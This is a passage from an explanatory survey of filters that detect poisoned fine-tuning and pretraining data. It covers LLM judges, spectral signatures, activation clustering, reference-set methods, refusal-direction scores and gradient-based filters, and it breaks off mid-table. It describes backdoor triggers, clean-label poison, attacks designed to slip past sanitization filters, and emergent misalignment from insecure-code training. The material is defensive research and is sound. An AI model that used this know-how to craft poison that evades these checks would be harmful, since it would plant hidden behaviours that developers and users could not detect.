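A developer can also ask a language model to judge each example against written criteria. This method needs no labelled training data, and the model can consider the request and the answer together. The developer can change the criteria at any time. The main drawback is the cost of running a large model on every example, which is manageable for 100,000 fine-tuning examples but not for a web-scale corpus.

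A first pass that takes little compute makes judges practical on larger collections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The transcripts were records of model activity, but the same method would work on training data.

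The saving comes at a price, because the judge never reads what the first pass lets through. If the first pass catches a share r<sub>1</sub> of the poison and the judge catches a share r<sub>2</sub> of the poison that reaches it, the overall recall is

r = r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub>

When a judge reviews only the samples flagged by a first pass, and each step catches 90% of the poisoned samples it receives, the two steps together catch 81%. The first pass should flag too many samples rather than too few, because the judge can clear false alarms but never receives the poisoned samples that the first pass missed.

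Verdicts also depend on which model judges. Li, Chen and colleagues had five models rate the harmfulness of the same 330 responses from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. A developer who switches judges should therefore set the cut-off again.

*TraceGuard* (2026) offers a broader comparison, with results for existing filters on 19 poisoned datasets of captioned images. One filter, VDC, uses AI models to check whether the image and the text agree. It caught 46.9% of the poison on average and removed 23.0% of the clean samples. Another filter, which needs less compute, scores how well each caption matches its image. It caught 36.5%. At its average rates, VDC would delete nearly 23,000 clean samples from the invented dataset and leave 266 of the 500 poisons.

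### Poison that reads like ordinary data

Unlike judges and classifiers, which check whether something is wrong with an example, anomaly detectors check whether it is unusual, so in principle they can find poison that breaks no rule. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge on the kind of data a company might collect from its users. They mixed 5,040 clean mathematics examples with 100 poisoned ones meant to make the model reveal other people's training questions.

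The researchers ran each detector on the questions, the answers and the two together, for nine tests in total. Five of the tests found no poison. The best result came from a detector run on the answers alone, which had an F1 score of 0.378, with 36.9% precision and 38.8% recall. The judge scored each example on criteria including safety, privacy and relevance to the task, and its F1 score was only 0.024. Its precision was 1.7%, slightly worse than the roughly 1.9% expected from picking examples at random.

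Even the best detector would not have stopped the attack. At a recall of 38.8%, it would leave about 61 of 100 poisons in the data, and Furukawa and Oprea found that with just 50, one model revealed 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The detectors also had an advantage that nobody has in practice, because the researchers knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned and set the cut-off to flag that share.

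A filter can even do worse than chance if it flags a trait that is less common in poisoned text than in clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text with high perplexity, on the theory that poisoned text tends to read awkwardly. At a setting that flagged 5% of clean samples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned samples in one test and none in another. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so its perplexity was lower.

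Draganov and colleagues confirmed that LLM judges and checks for unusual word frequencies stop standard poisoning attacks, but found that a judge with a full description of their own, subtler attack did not reliably stop it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned (acting against its developers' intentions). Content screening is therefore worth doing because it raises the skill an attacker needs, but a clean result is weak evidence that the data contains no poison. This is one reason researchers also work on filters such as *GradSentry* (2026), which examine how an example would change the model during training instead of how it reads.

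### Filtering more than once

If one pass leaves too much poison, an obvious response is to filter again. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing this systematically for harmful pretraining data. The developer trains a model, uses it to filter the data, trains a new model on what remains, and repeats. If every pass removes a share p of the harmful material still present, the share left after n passes is

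(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The passes can differ in effectiveness. In Young's example, one pass removes 80% of the harmful material and the next removes half of the rest, for a total of 90%. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

The formula assumes that each pass removes the same share of the remaining poison. Suppose again that a dataset contains 400 openly harmful answers and 100 clean-label samples, and that a filter catches every harmful answer but no clean-label sample. The first pass removes 80% of the poison. At that rate, 20 samples should remain after two passes and 4 after three, but all 100 clean-label samples remain however often the developer runs the filter. Young's method uses a new model for each pass, which might miss different samples. However, Young acknowledges that later passes may find less, and that models might become worse at recognising harmful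 text if they have never been trained on any.

Repeated filtering also removes more clean data. If each pass wrongly removes 1% of the clean examples still present, three passes over the invented dataset would delete about 2,955 of them. Young gives a formula for the most useful material that filtering can cost, but it doesn't allow for this kind of mistake. With S as the share of harmful documents removed, U as the number of useful documents and B as the number that are both useful and harmful, the share of useful documents kept is supposed to be at least

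1 − S × B / U

A filter that deleted the whole dataset would have S = 1 and keep no useful documents, but the formula would still give a share above zero if any useful documents were harmless.

A developer who can run another filtering pass will usually gain more from a different kind of filter than from repeating the same one. A poisoned sample that reads like ordinary text will probably get past a second filter that also checks wording, but one that checks something else may catch it.

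## Finding poison by how a model represents the examples

Two training examples can be worded alike and still affect a model differently. Some of that difference may show up in the model's representations. A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for an example on the way to its output. Each layer of the model turns the previous layer's vectors into new ones. An image classifier produces one vector per picture at each layer, but a language model produces one per token, so researchers use the last token's vector or average the vectors over the whole answer. Examples that a model processes similarly tend to have vectors close together.

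Filters based on representations rely on the model representing poisoned samples differently from clean ones. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue that backdoors tend to produce this difference because, when a trigger reliably predicts the planted label, training amplifies any sign of the trigger. In their experiments on photographs, the poison was undetectable in the raw pixels but stood out in the model's later layers. The drawback is that the developer has to train a model on the suspect data, use it to clean the data, and then train again from scratch.

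Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the filters check one class at a time, such as "frog". Fine-tuning data for language models has no such classes, so a developer would have to group the examples another way, perhaps by task or harm category.

### Distance from the class centre

The sphere rule averages the vectors in a class to find its centre μ, then scores each example x by its distance from that centre:

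‖x − μ‖

The filter discards the highest-scoring examples, so everything it keeps lies inside a sphere. It treats every direction as equally important. In a space with thousands of dimensions, ordinary differences in the other directions can mask a suspicious shift in one.

The slab rule looks at one direction only, the line between the centres of two classes, μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub>. With μ as the centre of the example's own class, the score is

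|(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>) · (x − μ)|

In a spam filter, for example, that line runs from ordinary mail to spam, so the slab rule would ignore unusual features of an email that are unrelated to spam. Both rules depend on the centres, which is why the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues that shifted the centres did so much damage.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues let the data determine which direction to look in. Their method has five steps for each class:

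1. Compute the vector of every example, using a model trained on the suspect data.
2. Subtract the class average from each vector, so that the vectors are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, known as the top singular direction.
4. Project each centred vector onto that direction and square the result. This is the example's outlier score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

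When poisoned samples all lie on one side of the clean data, they stretch the class in that direction, so the top singular direction tends to point towards them. The invented class below has five clean examples and two poisoned ones, each represented by a two-dimensional vector. The average vector is (6, 6).

| Example | Vector | Centred vector | Squared distance from centre | Spectral score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
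| Clean A | (8, 0) | (2, −6) | 40 | 8 |
| Clean B | (0, 8) | (−6, 2) | 40 | 8 |
| Clean C | (3, 4) | (−3, −2) | 13 | 12.5 |
| Clean D | (4, 3) | (−2, −3) | 13 | 12.5 |
| Clean E | (5, 5) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Poison F | (10, 10) | (4, 4) | 32 | 32 |
| Poison G | (12, 12) | (6, 6) | 72 | 72 |

The top direction here is the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The squared projections add up to 147 along it and 65 at right angles to it. The spectral score of a centred vector (a, b) is therefore (a + b)²/2, which for Poison F is (4 + 4)²/2 = 32.

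The two poisons have the highest spectral scores, but the sphere rule would remove clean examples A and B before Poison F. Tran and colleagues set the number of examples to remove from each class at 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons they expect. They would remove three here, including either C or D.

They also prove a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and poisoned vectors in any direction. The method separates the two groups if the distance between their averages, squared, is at least

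6σ²/ε

The condition requires a greater distance when poison is rarer. In the invented dataset from earlier, poison makes up 0.5% of all examples, and the required distance is about 35σ. Within a single harm category, poison makes up nearly 5%, and the required distance falls to about 11σ. Scoring each category separately should therefore help if the poison is concentrated in one of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

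Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images with a small mark and the wrong label. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of these images. In the worst run 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model misclassified only 2.0% of marked test images, down from 74.2% before filtering and close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean data more varied.

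*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature technique to models of program code. Every attack tested reached a 100% attack success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a model can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It might label one picture "frog" because the picture shows a frog, and another because the picture shows a plane with the trigger in the corner. The method takes each example's vector from the model's last hidden layer, reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions, and splits each class into two groups with the k-means algorithm. K-means places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the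 groups stop changing. The method usually treats the smaller group as suspect.

K-means produces two groups whether or not a class contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. A clean class of frog images might split into close-ups and distant shots. To tell a suspicious split from an ordinary one, developers often use the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores of clean image sets overlapped heavily with those of sets that included images carrying a trigger, and that many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

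Subtle triggers, such as the 2021 overview's example of a single pixel, may not produce a separate group. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors. It cut the attack success rate of one from 91% to 4%, while the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 95% to 90%. It made almost no difference to the other three.

### Nearest neighbours

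A nearest-neighbour filter scores each example using only the examples closest to it. The simplest version measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and discards isolated examples.

Another version, deep k-NN, flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. This suits an image attack called feature collision, in which the attacker slightly alters pictures of frogs until the model's vectors for them nearly match its vector for one particular picture of a plane. The pictures still look like frogs, so the label "frog" is correct, but a model trained on them may label that plane a frog. Deep k-NN can detect the altered pictures because their vectors lie among those of planes, which have a different label.

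On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that deep k-NN caught an average of 19 to 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack. Despite this low recall, the attack success rate never exceeded 20% after filtering, compared with up to 100% without a defence. The poisons that end up among the target's neighbours may be the ones that matter most to the attack, in which case recall would understate how well this filter works.

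For language models, a developer could use "refused" and "complied" as the labels. A harmful answer would then stand out if most of the examples near it were refusals of similar requests. This would not catch the kettle reviews, which have no label that could differ from those of nearby examples.

### Attacks that hide among clean data

The filters described so far worked best against attackers who made no effort to avoid them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters:

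- the sphere rule;
- the slab rule;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour;
- a filter that discards examples that a trained model fits badly;
- a filter that finds the main directions of variation in the data and discards examples that lie far outside them.

The last of these also uses singular directions, but it looks for the opposite of the unusually large value along the top direction that defines a spectral signature, so the study does not directly test Tran and colleagues' method.

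The attackers wanted to make a simple linear classifier less accurate in general, so they used no trigger. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error on a set of emails from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the filters had failed against them.

Koh and colleagues got past the neighbour filter by placing the poisons close together. If six poisons sit at almost the same point, each has five close neighbours and looks normal. They showed that against a linear model with two classes, an attacker needs only two distinct points, repeated many times. Deduplication should catch exact copies, so there is good reason to do it first. To get past the centre-based rules, they searched for the most damaging points within the permitted distance. They also chose poisons that the poisoned model would fit well, so that discarding badly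 fitted examples would not remove them.

Their attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and few real attackers would know all three. But an attacker could guess that a developer will look for outliers without knowing any of this.

Later attacks did the same to filters for neural networks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes clean-label poison whose training images do not show the trigger. The researchers ran spectral signatures on it and even identified the poisoned class for the filter. That class had about 800 images, and 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the filter flagged was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. In its best result, the filter caught nearly half of the poisoned images.

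In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) slightly alter correctly labelled pictures so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying one chosen image. They ran an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training images poisoned and averaged the results over six runs.

| Share of images removed | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by chance | Clean images removed by the filter |
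|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

The filter barely improved on chance. It removed 248 of the 2,000 poisons, a recall of about 12%. The test was hard for any outlier filter, though, because all the poisons were in one class and made up 40% of it. That is too many to count as outliers, and they would have pulled the class centre towards themselves. An attacker with a few hundred samples could not move the centre so easily. Even so, Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons were distributed much like the clean images, and a better cut-off would not fix that.

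### Comparing examples with verified ones

If poison doesn't have to be unusual, a developer needs something else to judge it against, and the natural choice is a reference set. Many filters need that set to be entirely clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a few poisoned examples get into it. One detector caught 99.95% of poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% after they replaced one of those images with a poisoned one.

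Zeng and colleagues then tested whether people could assemble a clean set by inspecting the images. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 poisoned datasets, each with a different attack. Every dataset had 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, of which 100 were poisoned, and three annotators checked each one. The annotators caught about 92% of the images that only had the wrong label. When the attacker had altered the image but left the correct label in place, they missed over 86%, compared with about 90% for guessing. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. The annotators saw only small, low-resolution photographs, so people might do better or worse with text, but the result suggests that a quick human check does not prove a sample is clean.

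Han and colleagues designed SAGE to work with a much smaller reference set that includes known poisons as well as clean examples. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: 20 clean ones, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. SAGE uses a separate model, trained on a different collection of photographs to place pictures of the same kind close together. It doesn't train anything on the reference set, because a classifier trained on 22 images would memorise them and fail.

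SAGE compares each training image with all the reference images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If s<sub>j</sub> is the similarity to reference image j, and g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, the estimated probability of poison is

Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τs<sub>j</sub>) g<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τs<sub>j</sub>)

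The number τ controls how heavily the closest reference images count. SAGE removes an image if the formula gives 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean references. If its similarity to both poisoned references is 0.8, the formula gives 0.57 and SAGE removes the image. With a similarity of 0.7 instead, the result is 0.27, which is too low for removal.

The main tests used three clean-label attacks without triggers, each at three strengths, with 500 poisons and 20 runs per setting. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, or up to 2% of the training set, of which roughly a third to a half were clean. The attack success rate afterwards was between 0% and 5%.

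SAGE removed far fewer clean images when the clean references covered every class equally. In a separate test, it removed about 180 to 220 with these balanced references and about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the clean references at random. The main results for the same attacks imply somewhat higher figures for the balanced set, about 350 to 500, but still far fewer than with random references. Random references probably do worse because, if the set has no clean frogs, an ordinary frog may resemble a poisoned reference more than any clean one.

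For the same reason, a developer applying this to fine-tuning data should probably include clean safety examples from every harm category. Without any from self-harm, for instance, the filter might delete many of the 600 safety examples in that category.

SAGE did less well in other tests. On a larger image collection, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack success rate (ASR) still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors, the ASR fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Han and colleagues haven't tested SAGE on text, and the model it uses to compare images was trained on photographs much like those in the tests.

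SAGE also needs at least one or two confirmed poisons, and the annotator study suggests that people will rarely find them just by looking. Han and colleagues expect them to come from forensic work, for example after an incident. That is plausible when a developer already knows about an attack and wants to find the remaining poisons. SAGE is less helpful against an attack that nobody has noticed, or against a second attacker whose poisons look nothing like the confirmed ones. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, but leave testing this to future work.

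### Finding samples that weaken refusals

Safety-degrading samples, such as the vinegar list, need a different approach because they don't have to be unusual in any way. Two recent methods measure how far a model's representation of an example lies in the direction of complying with harmful requests. The model must already refuse such requests, but neither method requires a first round of training on the suspect data.

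*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LARF, which first finds the layer that matters most for refusals. The researchers strengthened or weakened the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, and counted how often the model refused harmless requests from a set that it tends to refuse by mistake. Refusals changed most when they altered layer 13 in two Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

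The method then takes a set of harmful requests, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. It averages the vectors of the harmful pairs to get r<sub>unsafe</sub>, and those of the refusals to get r<sub>safe</sub>. An example with the vector r gets the score

cos(r, r<sub>unsafe</sub>) − cos(r, r<sub>safe</sub>)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the example resembles harmful answers more than it resembles refusals.

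To check the ranking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in one test. It complied with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples, 39% after training on the 1,000 with the highest scores, and 0% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

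Many of the high-scoring examples look like the vinegar list. More than half were point-by-point answers, and they were about two and a half times as long as the average answer. Li and colleagues suggest this is because refusals tend to be short, so training on long, helpful lists moves the model away from refusing.

Removing these examples helped less than one might expect from the ranking test. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from datasets on code, medicine and mathematics, and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The attack success rate on harmful requests was 0 to 6 percentage points lower than with a random baseline, and performance on the intended task hardly changed.

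Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but was more likely to comply with both. DataShield therefore measures compliance directly, using a compliance direction, v. To compute v, it takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average vector of the refusals from that of the harmful answers.

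DataShield picks the layer where this direction best separates the harmful answers from the refusals. For each layer, it computes the share of the variation along v that lies between the two groups. This share was highest at layer 14 in the Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. Each is one layer higher than LARF's choice, which may only be because the two methods number layers differently.

The score compares the answer in the training data with the one the model would have given anyway:

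(h<sub>training</sub> − h<sub>model</sub>) · v

Here h<sub>training</sub> and h<sub>model</sub> are the average vectors of the training answer and the model's own answer. Generating the model's own answer to every request would take too long, so DataShield uses the vector at the end of the request in place of h<sub>model</sub>. Zhang and colleagues ran both filters on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, a similar dataset, and removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples each time. The table shows the share of harmful requests in one test that the models complied with.

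| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all 10,000 | After LARF | After DataShield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
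| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

Training on fewer examples does not fully explain the improvement. With Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, another filter that also removed 2,000 examples lowered the figure only from 61.75% to 58.25%. But in most cases, the model was still far less safe after training on the filtered data than it had been before fine-tuning. Llama 3 trained on filtered Dolly data complied with 60% of the harmful requests, nearly five times its original rate. Li and colleagues say that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the damage, and recommend combining it with training methods that protect refusals.

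On one graphics processor, scoring 10,000 examples took about ten minutes with LARF and half an hour with DataShield. Neither study tested its filter on planted poison. Both filters would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model answer "cabbage", because that answer has nothing to do with complying with harmful requests.

Filtering this way could also make the model less useful. DataShield gave high scores to brainstorming and open-ended questions, and low scores to classification and to questions whose answers are in a supplied text. A few of the high-scoring examples were questionable, such as advice on faking a fever to get out of school. Most of the rest are probably the long, helpful answers that developers fine-tune models to give.

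## Finding poison by its effect on training

LARF and DataShield predict an example's effect from how a model currently represents it. A more direct approach is to calculate how training on the example would change the model.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To train on an example, a program measures the loss, which is high when the model predicts the example's answer badly. It then computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An example's gradient therefore describes how training on that example would change the model. Developers usually average the gradients of many examples, so computing them one at a time takes extra work.

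Poison can read like ordinary text, but the attack fails unless the poison changes the model in the way the attacker wants. Gradients can reveal this effect. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

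### Comparing two gradients

Suppose a training example has the gradient g, and a known bad answer has the gradient b. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the loss on the bad answer by approximately

−η(g · b)

The basic score is the inner product g · b, which multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. If the score is positive, training on the example lowers the loss on the bad answer, so the model becomes more likely to produce it.

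An invented model with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic, though real models have billions. In this example, the bad answer has the gradient (2, −1, 0).

| Training example (invented) | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vinegar list | (1, −2, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Long recipe | (4, 0, 8) | 8 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | (−2, 0, 1) | −4 | −0.8 |

The vinegar list scores 1 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on it would lower the loss on the bad answer by about 0.04, and training on the refusal would raise that loss by the same amount.

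The recipe has the highest inner product mainly because its gradient is large, and most of that gradient concerns the third weight, which doesn't affect the bad answer. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size and puts the vinegar list first. Neither measure is always right. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scored 200 training pairs by their influence on a model's refusals. Correcting for gradient size made the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless requests with answers swap places in the ranking, so the paper kept the uncorrected scores.

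Both scores describe one small step from the model's current weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and an example's gradient changes along the way.

### Finding backdoors without a known target

Someone facing an unknown backdoor has no bad answer to compare with. The filter in *GradSentry* needs none, because it looks only at the shape of each example's own gradient. It uses the gradient of the output layer, the last set of weights in a language model, which gives every possible next token a score. This gradient is a matrix, a grid of numbers with one row per token in the vocabulary. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and the strength of each pattern is its singular value. The filter works as follows:

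1. Compute the output layer's gradient for one example. Keep the first eighth of the rows and columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their total, which gives the shares p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>16</sub>.
3. Compute the normalised entropy, −Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub> / log 16. It is 0 if one pattern makes up the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
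4. Repeat this for every example and draw the distribution of the scores. If it has two peaks, put the cut-off in the valley between them. Otherwise use 0.7.
5. Remove every example that scores above the cut-off.

With four singular values instead of 16, strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 would give a score of 0.12, and strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would give 0.92.

The researchers argue that poisoned examples score higher because they teach two things at once, the normal answer and the response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more patterns. Longer answers may also raise the score. In every attack they tested, the poisoned answer was the correct answer plus an invitation to click a malicious link. The output layer's gradient contains one simple pattern per token, so a very short answer can produce only a few strong patterns, and adding a sentence allows more. If length explains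 much of the result, the filter might also remove clean examples with long answers, such as recipes and letters.

The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. It made the most mistakes on WebQA, a set of 3,401 web search questions of which 340 were poisoned. With BadNets, an attack that inserts rare strings such as "cf" into the question, it had a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 71.5%. Solving the F1 formula for precision gives

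P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.715 / 1.285 ≈ 0.56

At that precision, catching 340 poisons means removing about 611 examples. About 271 of these were clean, or 9% of the 3,061 clean examples.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a filter, GraCeFul, that uses the same layer's gradient. GraCeFul uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each example's gradient as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and keeps only the slowest. It reduces these to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

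The table compares the two on WebQA with BadNets, using the test results in *GradSentry*. It also includes CUBE, a filter that clusters representations instead of gradients. The counts are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Filter | Poisons left | Clean examples removed | ASR after training | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 340 | 0 | 84.6% | 39.4% |
| CUBE | 0 | about 620 (20%) | 0% | 38.7% |
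| GraCeFul | 39 | almost none | 0% | 39.4% |
| GradSentry | 0 | about 271 (9%) | 0% | 39.7% |

GraCeFul's recall was 88.5%, but it stopped the attack as completely as GradSentry did and lost almost no clean data. The 39 poisons it missed were too few to implant this backdoor, though another attack might succeed with that many. GradSentry lost 9% of the clean data, but this did not reduce the trained model's accuracy. Both studies count an attack as successful only if the output matches the expected text exactly, so the true ASR may be slightly above 0%.

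Like activation clustering, GraCeFul splits the data into two clusters even when none of it is poisoned, and it then discards one. On a clean version of WebQA, it kept 52% of the examples, while GradSentry kept 89%. GraCeFul also relies on poisoned examples being the minority. GradSentry scores each example separately, and its recall stayed at 100% as the share of poison varied from 1% to 90%.

Poison would be rarer than that in many real datasets, so the rate at which a filter removes clean examples matters more. If GradSentry performed on the invented dataset as it did on WebQA, it would remove all 500 poisoned examples and about 8,800 clean ones, for a precision of about 5%. At the rate for FreebaseQA, another of the four datasets, it would remove only about 44 clean examples. A developer should therefore test the filter on verified clean data of the same kind before relying on it.

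The results also depend on which layer the gradient comes from. When Wu and colleagues used the model's first layer instead of its last, GraCeFul did not work, and the attack success rate stayed between 60% and 99%. With several middle layers, GradSentry had a recall of 100% but an F1 score of only 18.18%, the same score a filter would get by removing the whole dataset when 10% of it is poisoned.

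*GradSentry* also reports attempts to evade its own filter by adding ordinary sentences to the poisoned requests and keeping at least half of the correct answer before the malicious link. The filter still caught every poisoned sample, but the link itself never changed. The paper acknowledges that it did not test an attacker who optimises the poison directly for a low score. Clean-label poison such as the kettle reviews, which has no fixed ending to detect, is also untested.

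### Scoring a whole fine-tuning dataset

Safety-degrading samples usually have no trigger or fixed response, so a filter for them needs a target. A set of harmful answers is the natural target, but computing and storing gradients for a large dataset is difficult. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF for this and applied it to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

SimpleLoRIF saves most of its time by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. The calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop early. In the researchers' tests, this made the scoring about 92% faster than using all the blocks. The method also compresses the gradient of each layer to a 32-by-32 grid by random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. It then approximates the grid with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead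 of 1,024. To compare a training example with a target example, whose lists are u′ and v′, it adds up over the layers

(u · u′)(v · v′)

This is exactly the inner product of the two approximated grids, and the program never has to rebuild them.

The researchers computed the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Processing all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 31 milliseconds of one chip's time per example. The target was a set of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset. The researchers grouped these answers into clusters and scored each training example by comparing it with the cluster centres. Then they removed the 20% of Tulu 3 with the highest scores, nearly 188,000 examples, and called the rest SafeTulu.

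To test it, they fine-tuned models on the full dataset, on SafeTulu, and on two other versions that were also 20% smaller. One left out random examples, and the other left out those a language model had rated least safe. The table shows the ASR of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

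| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | LLM judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for every model, although the gradients came from a smaller model that wasn't one of those tested. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" for the three small models is relative. The largest absolute drop was 10.7 percentage points, for Qwen. Against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several messages, the drop was 3 to 7 points. Scores for general knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

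The comparison slightly understates the judge's performance, which was better when it removed less. On Llama 3.2, its best ASR was 35.0%, when it removed 10%, but that is still worse than SafeTulu's 30.3%. The Olmo result is the least certain because SafeTulu and the judge are 5 points apart and each figure has a standard error of more than 2.

The removal rate varied widely between parts of the dataset, and the removed examples give some idea of what the score responds to. In one mathematics collection, removed examples were 1.7 times as likely as kept ones to contain an error message from a failed Python program. In another collection, the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of complying. Length doesn't explain the choices well. LARF tended to flag long answers, whereas the examples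 removed here were clearly shorter than average in six of the eleven main parts of the dataset and longer in two.

### Tracing broad misbehaviour back to insecure code

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could link training data to harm on a different subject. Their test case was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave generally. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

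The researchers took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

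| Model used for the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
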